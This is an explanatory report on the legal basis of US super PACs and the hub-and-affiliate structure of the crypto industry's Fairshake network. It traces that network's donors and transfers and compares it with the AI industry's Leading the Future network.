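# Fairshake's hub-and-affiliate super PAC design and its copy by Leading the Future

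## What is a super PAC, and why may one fund another without limit?

Fairshake is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The cryptocurrency industry funds it, and it passes money to two other super PACs, Defend American Jobs for Republican races and Protect Progress for Democratic ones. Leading the Future copied this arrangement for the artificial intelligence industry, with American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. It started in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

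Each network has a hub, which takes in most of the donations, and affiliates, which each get most of their money from the hub and spend it on one party's contests. A hub can give an affiliate millions of dollars in a single payment, while an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may give another committee at most $5,000 a year. The difference comes from two court rulings and two administrative opinions, all issued in the first seven months of 2010.

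### The rulings of 2010

American law treats a gift to a candidate differently from money people spend on their own message. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court has accepted limits on political money as a guard against corruption, meaning narrowly the trading of favours for cash, and it has seen little of that danger when the spender and the candidate do not work together. The law calls such spending an independent expenditure. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) receives campaign finance reports and enforces the law on them. Its filing instructions define an independent expenditure as payment for a communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate, made without cooperation or consultation with a candidate, a party or their agents (FEC, 2016).

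In January 2010, in *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court overturned the ban on corporate independent expenditures. The majority reasoned that these expenditures neither corrupt candidates nor appear to, so the government has no grounds to stop a company from funding them from its own treasury. The ruling allowed companies to buy their own advertisements, but it did not directly settle whether many donors could pool large sums in a committee that would buy advertisements for them, because a separate limit applied to contributions to committees.

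The federal appeals court in Washington took up that question two months later in the case of SpeechNow.org, a group that made only independent expenditures, with money from individuals. On 26 March 2010, as the FEC's *AO 2011-12* (2011) recounts, the full court held that limits on individuals' contributions to such groups were unconstitutional. It reasoned from *Citizens United* that because independent spending cannot corrupt, contributions that pay for it cannot corrupt either. It upheld the requirement that such groups register and report their donors.

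*SpeechNow* covered only individuals. The FEC extended it that July through two advisory opinions, which are written answers to committees asking whether a plan is lawful. Anyone whose plan matches the facts in all material respects may rely on the answer. The FEC told the Club for Growth, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may do some political work and need not publish its donors, that it could set up and run a committee solely for independent expenditures. The committee could ask individuals for unlimited sums, even to fund a particular advertisement.

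The other applicant, a committee named Commonsense Ten, wanted to accept unlimited money from corporations, labour unions and other political committees as well as from individuals. The FEC's commissioners agreed in *Advisory Opinion 2010-11* (2010). They reasoned that corporations, unions and committees could already spend without limit on their own, and that individuals could already pool money without limit. They wrote that it "necessarily follows" that all of them may give without limit to a group that makes only independent expenditures.

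The hub design depends on the words "political committees" in that opinion. A super PAC is itself a political committee, so it may give another super PAC any amount. The FEC's current guidance, *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, lists "other political committees" among the sources that may give without limit and makes no exception for super PACs. The reasoning in *SpeechNow* also applies. Money that moves from hub to affiliate stays among committees that may not give to candidates, so if the original gift could not corrupt anyone, passing it along adds no risk of corruption.

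The commissioners decided only what a super PAC may receive, because Commonsense Ten had promised to give nothing to any other committee. They also attached a model letter for new super PACs, in which the treasurer promises not to use unlimited money for contributions "to federal candidates or committees". Taken literally, those words would rule out a hub. But the promise exists to keep unlimited money away from candidates, and a payment to another super PAC does not give them any of it. Super PACs have openly reported such payments to one another for years.

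### Why affiliation binds ordinary PACs and not these

Under section 30116 of Title 52 of the U.S. Code, a person or political committee may still give an ordinary PAC at most $5,000 a year. Congress tied several other limits in the same section to inflation but left this one fixed.

Without a further rule, a company could get around a per-committee limit by founding twenty PACs and having each give a candidate the maximum. To prevent this, Congress provided in paragraph (a)(5) that contributions by committees established, financed, maintained or controlled by the same corporation, union, person or group count as coming from one committee. The implementing regulation (11 CFR 110.3, which works together with the definition in 100.5(g)) treats contributions the committees receive the same way. The twenty PACs therefore share one limit on what they can give each candidate, and a donor who gives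 $5,000 to one of them has reached the year's limit for all twenty.

The law's name for such committees is "affiliated committees". The term is narrower than the everyday sense in which a hub has affiliates. According to the eCFR's *Contribution limitations for affiliated committees and political party committees; transfers*, the online text of the regulation, the FEC weighs ten factors where the relationship is not plain from the structure of a company or union. They include

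- power to direct the other committee or to hire and dismiss its officers;
- officers or employees in common;
- an active part in founding the other committee;
- money for the other committee in a significant amount or on an ongoing basis;
- a similar pattern of donors.

A hub that supplies most of an affiliate's budget appears to meet the fourth of these factors. That alone does not necessarily decide the question, because the commissioners consider each factor in the context of the whole relationship.

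Affiliation also lets committees move lawful money among themselves without limit, because the law treats them as one committee, according to the FEC's *Affiliation of nonconnected PACs*. Two affiliated ordinary PACs could therefore transfer $10 million between them, but they would have trouble raising that much. Ordinary PACs may not take corporate treasury money, and 2,000 people would have to give the full $5,000 in a single year to reach that sum.

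Sharing a contribution limit means little for super PACs because no such limit applies to them. A hub could lawfully send $10 million to its Republican affiliate whether or not the two are affiliated committees. If they are, the regulation exempts the payment from the contribution limits, and if they are not, *Advisory Opinion 2010-11* permits one political committee to contribute any amount to a super PAC.

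Affiliation still has some smaller consequences. A rule in the eCFR requires committees to name their affiliated committees when they register. A tie to an ordinary PAC that gives to candidates could also matter. Commonsense Ten had assured the commissioners that it had no such tie, so a committee that did have one could not simply rely on the answer Commonsense Ten received.

### What the law still forbids and requires

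A super PAC may not contribute to a federal candidate or party, in cash or in kind. It therefore may not coordinate its spending with a candidate, because Section 30116 treats spending "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate as a contribution to that candidate. If a campaign asks a super PAC for a $1 million advertisement and the super PAC buys it, the super PAC has made an illegal $1 million contribution.

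This rule applies to a super PAC's dealings with candidates, parties and their agents, but not with other super PACs. A hub and its affiliates may therefore share a strategy, a budget and a list of races, as long as none of them plans its spending with a campaign or party.

On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) pointed out that super PACs still may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Lawyers at Skadden expected parties to become more attractive to donors and super PACs to remain popular (*NRSC v. FEC*, 2026).

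Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and corporations chartered by Congress may not give to super PACs. Everyone else may, but the super PAC must report its donors. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that these reports can leave out the original source of the money, for instance when the donor is a nonprofit.

In election years, PACs may report either quarterly or monthly, according to the FEC's (2006) instructions for Form 3X, the form they file. They also file a report shortly before the general election, covering activity through the 20th day before the vote, and another due 30 days after it. For the election of 3 November 2026, the pre-election report covered activity through 14 October, and the post-election report was due on 3 December. A hub that received a donation on 15 October therefore did not have to disclose it publicly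 until a month after the vote.

Spending comes to light faster, because a committee must notify the FEC within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000. In the last three weeks before an election, up to the final day, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each advertisement must also carry a disclaimer that names the committee that paid for it and states that no candidate authorised it. The federal rule doesn't require donors' names, so an affiliate's advertisement may name only the affiliate, even when the hub supplied all the money.

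### Lines 22 and 23

A hub reports a payment to its affiliate on one of two lines of Form 3X. If it regards the affiliate as an affiliated committee in the legal sense, it enters the payment on line 22, which is for transfers to affiliated committees. Otherwise it uses line 23, which is for contributions to candidates and other political committees. Either way, it must list the payment individually, however small.

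Money the hub reports sending on line 22 should appear on line 12 of the affiliate's report, for transfers from affiliated committees, and money the hub reports on line 23 should appear on the affiliate's line 11(c), for contributions from other political committees. When the affiliate buys an advertisement, it reports the cost on line 24, for independent expenditures, and gives the details on a separate schedule.

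Ordinary PACs also report their contributions to candidates on Line 23, so a large figure there can look like money for candidates when it went to another super PAC. The same dollar also counts as a receipt twice, once when the donor pays the hub and again when the hub pays the affiliate, so adding up the receipts of all the committees in a network overstates what the network raised by the amount of the transfers. These payments are transfers in the everyday sense of the word, whichever line they appear on.

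### Maine's challenge to *SpeechNow*

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a legislature may limit gifts to super PACs. The hub's legal basis is an appeals court's extension of *Citizens United*, which the FEC then extended further. In practice that basis has been secure, because five other federal appeals courts adopted the same reasoning within three years, but Maine has now challenged it.

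In November 2024 nearly 75 percent of Maine's voters approved a ballot initiative to limit contributions to PACs. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, the act bars individuals and entities from giving any one PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local races, and bars the PAC from spending any excess on them. Two Maine PACs, Dinner Table Action and For Our Future, sued together with their founder, and on 15 July 2025 a magistrate judge permanently blocked the law. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), the judge held that *Citizens United* rules out such caps. The Chamber had filed a brief against the law.

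Maine's defenders reply that *SpeechNow* misread *Citizens United*. Equal Citizens (2025), a party to the case, relies on a passage in which the Supreme Court called contribution limits "an accepted means to prevent quid pro quo corruption". The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who works with the group, develops the argument in *If not now, when?* (2026). He writes that *Citizens United* concerned the link between a speaker and a candidate, which the law already cuts by forbidding them to coordinate. *SpeechNow* concerned the link between a donor and a candidate, and no law forbids those two to talk. A donor could strike a bargain with a senator and give $10 million to a super PAC that knows nothing about it, and the super PAC would still be independent.

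This is a gap in the 2010 reasoning. By Lessig's account, the Maine judge accepted that gifts to super PACs can corrupt, but the result did not change because the judge considered the precedent binding. An appeals court has more freedom, but to rule differently it would have to break with every other circuit that has ruled on the point. *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026. News coverage over the following weeks reported no decision.

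A victory for Maine would have little effect on either network at first, because the act does not cover races for Congress or the presidency. In Maine's state races, however, the cap on "entities" would appear to apply to a hub as well as its donors, so a hub could give an affiliate only $5,000 a year for independent expenditures there.

The larger effect would come through the Supreme Court. The Maine Policy Institute, a think tank in the state, expects that a disagreement among the appeals courts could force the justices to take the case, and that they would probably decline it if Maine loses. If the justices side with Maine, the federal $5,000 limit could be enforced again, since Congress never repealed it. The FEC would also lose *SpeechNow* as its basis for allowing corporate gifts.

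A hub could not use affiliation to get around that. If the three committees in a network were legally affiliated, they could still move money freely among themselves, but each donor would have a single $5,000 allowance for all three. If they were not, a donor could give $5,000 to each, but the hub could send each of the other two only $5,000 a year. Companies and wealthy individuals could still spend millions on independent ads, because *Citizens United* and *Buckley* would stand, but they would have to buy the ads separately and put their own names on them.

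## How does Fairshake divide money and work among its three committees?

The cryptocurrency industry had tried the hub design before Fairshake existed. In the 2022 midterms, a super PAC called GMI PAC funded Web3 Forward, which backed Democrats, and Crypto Innovation, which backed Republicans. GMI PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2022), a registration form it filed that February, lists Web3 Forward as a related committee at the same Washington address. GMI PAC began paying Crypto Innovation in April. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Crypto Innovation in the 2022 cycle* lists 13 payments through October, totaling $3.15 million.

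On the same form, GMI PAC made the FEC's standard promise not to contribute to federal candidates or committees. It still funded Crypto Innovation, so it presumably read the promise as covering only candidates.

The filings show only loose links between GMI PAC and Fairshake. GMI PAC's treasurer was Michael Carcaise, while Brandon Philipczyk signs Fairshake's reports. GMI PAC's assistant treasurer used an email address at DDC Public Affairs, a Washington consultancy. In 2026 Fairshake paid that firm $1,625 for compliance services, and Protect Progress paid it $17,000 for a database licence. Payments that small suggest little more than a shared supplier. GMI PAC also kept an account at FTX US, the American arm of the crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022, but FTX is not among Fairshake's listed donors.

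### The committees and their backers

Fairshake registered with the FEC on 23 March 2023, Defend American Jobs on 29 March and Protect Progress on 18 August. The newsletter Citation Needed runs a tracker, Follow the Crypto, whose pages *FairShake*, *Defend American Jobs* and *Protect Progress* each cover one committee's 2024 cycle.

Most of the money comes from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz. By December 2024, according to LittleSis' *Fairshake*, Coinbase had given the hub $93.5 million and Ripple $45 million. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $33.5 million each.

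These donors give in a few very large payments. Fairshake's *Summary Page of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024) reports income of $85 million for May 2024. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz each gave $25 million of that, and Jump Crypto, the crypto arm of a trading group, gave $10 million. All other income that month was about $9,000.

The same companies paid for the 2026 midterms. For the 2025–26 cycle Citation Needed's *FairShake* counts $64.3 million from Coinbase, $48.5 million from Ripple and $24 million from Andreessen Horowitz, together 93 percent of the $147.1 million the network raised from outside. (That count includes $23 million that Coinbase gave in December 2024, which LittleSis counts too.)

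Fairshake and Protect Progress amended their registration forms on 14 December 2023, according to ProPublica's *Fairshake STATEMENT OF ORGANIZATION Filings* and *Protect Progress STATEMENT OF ORGANIZATION Filings*. Andreessen Horowitz had given Fairshake $14 million the day before, and Ripple gave it $20 million the day after. The timing fits a network preparing for its first big round of donations, but the dates alone don't prove a connection.

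Follow the Crypto described the committees as closely tied in the 2024 cycle, although they did not acknowledge the ties. In their 2026 reports, the three committees present themselves to the FEC as legally affiliated. Fairshake enters its payments on line 22, and both affiliates enter the money on line 12.

Fairshake, the hub, shares its administration with Protect Progress, the Democratic affiliate. Philipczyk is treasurer of both, and Protect Progress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists an address in the same building as Fairshake's in St Paul, Minnesota. Bison Strategies, which both committees pay for compliance work, also has its address there, so the committees may simply be using the firm's address. They also use the same bank. Defend American Jobs has a different treasurer, Lisa Lisker, an office in Alexandria, Virginia, and a Virginia bank.

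### Transfers in 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 cycle Defend American Jobs raised $59.1 million, of which $54.55 million, or 92 percent, came from Fairshake. Protect Progress raised $36.7 million and got $31.7 million of it, or 86 percent, from the hub. Follow the Crypto dates each transfer:

| Month | To Defend American Jobs | To Protect Progress |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $0.15 million | $0.3 million |
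| February 2024 | $5 million | $5 million |
| May 2024 | $5 million | none |
| June 2024 | $4.9 million | $4.9 million |
| July 2024 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| August 2024 | $20 million | $10 million |
| September 2024 | $15 million | $5 million |
| October 2024 | none | $2 million |

Until July the hub gave the two affiliates almost equal amounts, apart from an extra $5 million for the Republican one in May. From August to October it sent Defend American Jobs $35 million and Protect Progress $17 million. The Republican affiliate spent most of its money that year on the Ohio Senate race, where it spent $40 million supporting the Republican Bernie Moreno.

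The three committees' receipts for that cycle add up to $258.3 million, but $86.25 million of that is transfers among the committees. Excluding those transfers, they received $172 million from outside, according to the tracker's pages. The spending figures don't double-count money as long as they cover only advertising. They are $40.7 million for the hub, $56.3 million for Defend American Jobs and $34.5 million for Protect Progress.

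In 2026 Fairshake, the hub, again kept nearly all the money until an affiliate needed it. On 1 January it held $191 million of the three committees' $193 million. From January to May it took in only $380 in contributions but $2.7 million in bank interest, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

Fairshake also entered the transfers on line 22 of that report, at $24 million for May and $50 million for the year so far. The itemised pages list the May transfers as four payments: $9 million to each affiliate at the start of the month and $3 million to each on 28 May.

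Defend American Jobs received $27 million of the $50 million in transfers in the first half of the year, none of it in June, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The other $23 million must therefore have gone to Protect Progress. Neither affiliate had much in reserve. Defend American Jobs ended June with $172,166 after spending $27.2 million on advertising since January. In the first half of 2025, Protect Progress had received no transfers, and its only contribution was $250,000 from Ripple, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025).

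The even split ended in the autumn, as it had in 2024. The hub sent Defend American Jobs more than $24 million in September, according to *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race* (Tomlin, 2026). Together with the $50 million transferred up to May, that brought transfers to at least $74 million by the end of September.

The hub supplied more over the whole 2025–26 cycle. By Citation Needed's count, the two affiliates spent $135.1 million on advertising and raised less than $9 million from outside. They had only a few million dollars left over from 2024, so the hub must have supplied the rest, roughly $120 million.

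### One race from donor to advertisement

The 2026 special Senate election in Ohio was the network's largest target. Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, supported the Clarity Act, a bill to set rules for cryptocurrency. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, had chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a prominent critic of the industry.

The donors had given their money long before the race began in earnest. For example, Ripple gave the hub $25 million in August 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz gave $23.8 million that December. Fairshake pools these gifts, so nobody can match a donor's dollar to a particular advertisement.

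Tomlin found that Defend American Jobs spent about $24 million on Ohio in September, nearly the same amount it received from Fairshake that month. About $18.6 million of this supported Husted and $5.7 million opposed Brown. Fairshake reported the transfer on 20 October, two weeks before the vote.

Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026) quoted a Politico report that another $9 million in spending had taken the total above $55 million. Citation Needed counts $36.9 million spent for Husted and $19.7 million against Brown, all through Defend American Jobs.

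The affiliate Defend American Jobs pays one firm to make an advertisement and another to buy the airtime. In Alabama's Republican Senate runoff in June, where it supported Barry Moore, it paid Dockside Strategies $14,600 for production and Main Street Media Group just over $1 million for airtime, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

Broadcasters must publish their orders for political advertisements, and these also name the affiliate. The FCC, which regulates broadcasting, keeps an online archive called *Political Files* that includes a station's contract for Ohio advertisements from 22 August to 3 September 2024. The customer is Defend American Jobs, which had received $20 million from Fairshake two weeks before the contract's start date.

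Brown (2026), in *The crypto crowd thinks they can buy this Senate seat*, told supporters that "the crypto PAC Fairshake" had announced $30 million in attack advertisements and then $15 million more. The filings attribute the spending to Defend American Jobs, but the money came from Fairshake.

### The hub's own advertisements

Fairshake also buys advertisements under its own name. In the 2026 Democratic primary for U.S. Senate in Illinois, the network spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton, which Citation Needed attributes to Fairshake and Protect Progress together. Fairshake itself spent $13.3 million on independent expenditures from January through April 2026 and nothing in May.

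In the 2024 general election, the hub supported House candidates of both parties. That October it paid about $750,000 for airtime for Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, and two sums of about $60,000 for Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat. The committees do not divide their work strictly by type of election, since the hub also paid for primary campaigning in Illinois and both affiliates also advertised in general elections.

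The hub's share of the network's advertising spending has fallen from about 31 percent in the 2024 cycle to 12 percent in 2025–26, when Defend American Jobs accounted for 68 percent.

Fairshake also pays for much of the research and advice. In May 2026, when it bought no advertising, it paid a total of about $128,000 to Global Strategy Group and Tulchin Research, which poll for Democrats. It also paid $30,000 to Guidant Polling and Strategy, which did research for Defend American Jobs a few weeks later. Dockside Strategies, which makes the Republican affiliate's advertisements, received $25,000 for strategic advice.

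### Why divide the network by party?

Fairshake says it aims to elect pro-crypto lawmakers of either party, according to Citation Needed. This stated reason for working with both parties doesn't explain why the organisers need a separate committee for each, since a single super PAC may support both Democrats and Republicans. Explanations for the separate committees are inferences from how the network behaves.

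The most likely reason for the split is that a voter in a Democratic primary may distrust an advertisement from a group that also pays for Republican campaigns. The disclaimer only has to name the committee that bought the advertisement. Citation Needed similarly argues that the split lets the network enter both parties' primaries while presenting itself as nonpartisan.

A Massachusetts primary shows why a party-friendly name is useful. In August 2026 Protect Progress spent $94,763.80 on mail supporting Representative Jake Auchincloss. Jason Poulos, a rival for the Democratic nomination, then had to explain to voters who was behind the name. In *The Crypto Money in Our Primary Comes From Trump's Tech Allies* (2026), he traced the money to Fairshake and pointed out that the network also had a Republican affiliate. Still, the organisers evidently don't consider a party-friendly name essential,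 since they used the hub's own name against Stratton in a Democratic primary.

Consultants may be another reason for the separate committees. American campaign firms usually work for a single party, and some might lose clients if they took money from a committee that helps the other side. The separate treasurers, banks and media buyers fit this explanation. But Fairshake itself hires Democratic pollsters while it funds Republican campaigns, so at least some firms will work for a committee that helps the other party.

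There is little sign that dividing the network attracted donors who wanted to help only one party. In the 2024 cycle, Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz each gave $1.5 million directly to Defend American Jobs and the same amount to Protect Progress. The one large exception was the investor Ron Conway, who gave $500,000 to Protect Progress and does not appear on Follow the Crypto's lists for the other two committees.

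Some donors who favor one party use a committee outside the network. Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in the 2024 cycle. In the 2026 Ohio race, a separate super PAC, the Digital Freedom Fund, spent $5.9 million supporting Husted and opposing Brown. According to Tomlin, most of its support comes from the Winklevoss Capital Fund.

The filings best support a fourth explanation, that holding the money in the hub lets Fairshake wait to see which races matter and then move its budget from one party to the other without asking donors again. In both cycles it funded the affiliates almost equally in the spring and favoured the Republican one in the autumn. By Citation Needed's count for 2025–26, the network spent $74.8 million supporting Republicans and $30.5 million supporting Democrats. It spent another $35.7 million opposing Democrats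 and nothing opposing Republicans.

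## What did Leading the Future copy, and what did it change?

Leading the Future went public on 25 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Its founders wanted to elect candidates of either party who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence, and to defeat those who favour stricter rules. Citation Needed's tracker page, *Leading the Future*, describes the network as "explicitly modeled" on Fairshake. The two networks have nearly the same parts and some of the same people. But "explicitly" suggests that the founders acknowledged the model, and they did not do so in their launch statements.

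### The launch statements

Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the founders' press release. They promised a "structured ecosystem of federal and state Super PACs" and 501(c)(4) nonprofits, and called it the AI industry's first comprehensive, bipartisan effort of its kind. They did not mention Fairshake, although Josh Vlasto, one of the two leaders, was Fairshake's spokesman at the time. The paragraph about him covers only his consulting firm and earlier jobs with Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. They also did not say that they would set up a separate committee for each party.

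In a joint statement to the Wall Street Journal, Vlasto and the other leader, the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that their network would be the "counterforce". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted the statement for Fortune in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, called the launch a milestone in the firm's long-term strategy and spoke of a race with China, according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. Neither article quotes any of them on Fairshake.

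The comparison with Fairshake came from journalists. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* credits the Wall Street Journal with the statement that Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake. The Journal's reporters were in touch with the founders and may have heard this from them, but the passages that other outlets repeated do not show that they did. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the new network hoped to parallel Fairshake's success, without attributing this to anyone. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, thought the resemblance was impossible to miss. NBC News made the same comparison that October.

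Campaign finance groups later compared Leading the Future to Fairshake too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes the AI donors as "closely tracking" the crypto industry's model. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the watchdog Public Citizen counts Leading the Future among a new kind of super PAC that follows Fairshake's method of building a very large fund, then using it to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. The staffing and the filings support these outside judgements.

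### Shared people and donors

Vlasto is the clearest link between Fairshake and Leading the Future. He had been Fairshake's spokesman since 2023, according to Moore, and he kept that role after he took charge of Leading the Future. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that has worked for every major Republican national and state committee, according to the release. He also became global chair for communications and advocacy at Stagwell, the firm's parent company, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The hub therefore has one leader with Democratic connections and one with Republican connections.

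Chris Lehane, a political consultant who sits on Coinbase's board, is a less visible link between the two groups. Molly White, who writes the Citation Needed newsletter, reports that Lehane helped establish Fairshake, later became an executive at OpenAI and is one of the people behind Leading the Future. She treats Lehane and Vlasto as evidence that the same operatives run both campaigns in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. The evidence for Lehane's role comes from press reports, since the founders did not name him in their release.

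Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks. For the 2025–26 cycle, Citation Needed counts $50 million from the firm and its founders to Leading the Future and $24 million to Fairshake.

Shortly before New York's June 2026 primary, White found that the two networks' Republican affiliates, Defend American Jobs and American Mission, had both been active in seven races and had backed the same candidate every time. In Illinois's 2nd District, AI money supported one candidate while crypto money opposed a rival. White doubts these overlaps are a coincidence because the networks share staff. The law would allow the networks to plan together, but the overlap alone is weak evidence that they did, since two networks looking for Republicans friendly to technology companies would often choose the same ones.

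A separate Democratic committee seems to have been useful to at least one donor, the investor Ron Conway, who gave to both networks. In 2024 Fairshake's network announced $12 million of advertising for Sherrod Brown's Republican challenger in Ohio, just before Conway was due to meet Schumer about crypto legislation. Moore recounts that Conway sent an angry email to Andreessen Horowitz's founders and others and broke with the group. A year later he backed Leading the Future, but gave $500,000 to its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, and nothing to the hub. He had done the same at Fairshake, where his money went to Protect Progress.

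### The parts side by side

| Part | Crypto network | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
| Republican affiliate | Defend American Jobs | American Mission |
| Democratic affiliate | Protect Progress | Think Big |
| Nonprofit | Nearest match: Stand With Crypto Alliance, a project Coinbase founded | Build American AI |
| Committee for a single issue | None | Building the Future |

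The first three rows match exactly, and the party affiliates do the same job in both networks. In Utah, Think Big advertised that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, Leading the Future's network promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) set the two advertisements side by side. Separate committees let the network run both under different names.

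Leading the Future's hub buys a smaller share of its network's advertising under its own name than Fairshake does. Fairshake bought 12 percent of its network's advertising in 2025–26. By Citation Needed's count, three affiliates bought virtually all of the Leading the Future network's $37.6 million in advertising, with Think Big spending $18.7 million, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future $2.5 million.

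The AI network also depends on fewer donors. Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the roughly $75.9 million that its federal committees received from outside donors. Fairshake's largest donors are two operating companies, Coinbase and Ripple. OpenAI has no such role in Leading the Future's filings because its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave as individuals.

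### Build American AI and the later committees

The founders planned the nonprofit side from the start. In the release, they said the 501(c)(4)s would develop policy, score legislators, organise supporters and answer critics quickly. Moore noted that Stand With Crypto had also scored candidates, so this part of the plan also had a precedent in crypto, although Coinbase had founded that project.

Build American AI took on this work under Nathan Leamer. He oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state AI rules, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*. One known donor to the nonprofit is Leading the Future, which listed $500,000 in "other disbursements" in its 2025 report to the FEC. The itemised page shows that the whole sum went to Build American AI as a donation on 9 October 2025.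 A nonprofit is not a political committee, so the payment did not belong on the lines for transfers or contributions to committees.

That donation would cover only a twentieth of the $10 million campaign, so other donors paid for nearly all of it unless the hub gave more in 2026. Citation Needed argues that routing money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures its original source. The sources of the hub's 2025 income were not obscured this way, since every contribution came from a named person or company and none came from Build American AI.

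The hub also funded a state committee, American Mission Florida, in line with the release's promise of state super PACs. Its organisers later added Building the Future, a federal super PAC for candidates who favour data centres, the large computing sites AI companies need. It began advertising in mid-October 2026. By 1 December it had spent $2.51 million, all of it supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). American Mission spent about $2.7 million on the same candidate.

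Fairshake sorts its committees by party. Building the Future departs slightly from that design because it is organized around an issue, although its only candidate was a Republican whom American Mission could have supported alone. It had reported no income by 30 September, so the reports up to that date do not show who paid for its advertisements. Transformer's tracker also lists Race for the Future as part of the network, but that committee had raised and spent nothing as of 31 March 2026.

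### From $50.3 million to the affiliates

The hub received its first large gift on 22 August 2025, three days before the public launch, when Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million. The hub attributed half of the gift to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 the same day. On 12 September, Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million. These gifts totaled $50.1 million, and bank interest brought the hub's income for the year to $50.3 million.

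The hub spent little of this in 2025. Apart from the donation to Build American AI, it paid $539,000 in running costs. Of that, $386,000 went to Prusik Partners, a consultancy in Henderson, Nevada, where the hub also has its address. On 15 December the hub sent $5 million to each affiliate.

Those two payments from the hub made up 91 percent of Think Big's 2025 receipts and 95 percent of American Mission's. FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* (2026) lists those receipts as $5.5 million for Think Big and $5.25 million for American Mission. Fairshake supplied slightly smaller shares of its affiliates' money in the 2024 cycle.

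Andreessen and Horowitz gave the hub another $25 million in February 2026, and it had more than $51 million at the end of March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The hub paid out $13.35 million that quarter, most of it in two more payments of $5 million to the affiliates, according to its first-quarter report to the FEC (2026). In the second quarter it doubled those payments to $10 million each and finished June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

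| Period | To American Mission | To Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $5 million | $5 million |
| January–March 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |
| April–June 2026 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $20 million | $20 million |

By the end of June, Leading the Future had passed on $40 million to its affiliates, a little over half of the $75.1 million it had received from donors. Outside donors had given $500,000 directly to Think Big and $250,000 to American Mission. Since the launch, the hub had supplied about 98 percent of Think Big's funding and 99 percent of American Mission's, so these affiliates rely on their hub even more than Fairshake's do.

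Leading the Future did not need large autumn transfers like Fairshake's, because its two affiliates had received more by June than the $35 million they spent on advertising in the whole cycle. The network still held $34 million as of the last filings before 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The hub probably still held most of this money.

Spending was also nearly even between the two sides' affiliates, with Think Big spending $18.7 million and American Mission and Building the Future together spending $18.8 million. But the network spent more supporting Republicans ($18.8 million) than Democrats ($10.6 million), because $8.2 million of Think Big's money went to opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. Like Fairshake, the network opposed no Republicans.

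### Does it matter that the hub used line 23?

Fairshake reports its payments on line 22, as transfers to affiliated committees. Leading the Future reported the $10 million for 2025 on line 23, as contributions, and left line 22 at zero. The itemised page also lists the payments to American Mission and Think Big under line 23, each with the description "contribution expense".

The payments are lawful whichever line they are reported on, but the line Leading the Future chose means it did not present its affiliates to the FEC as affiliated committees. One could dispute that treatment, because the FEC considers ongoing, significant funding among other factors, and a single committee supplied more than 90 percent of the money. If the FEC decided that the three committees were affiliated, the network would probably have to correct its registrations and reports, but it would not have exceeded any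 limit.

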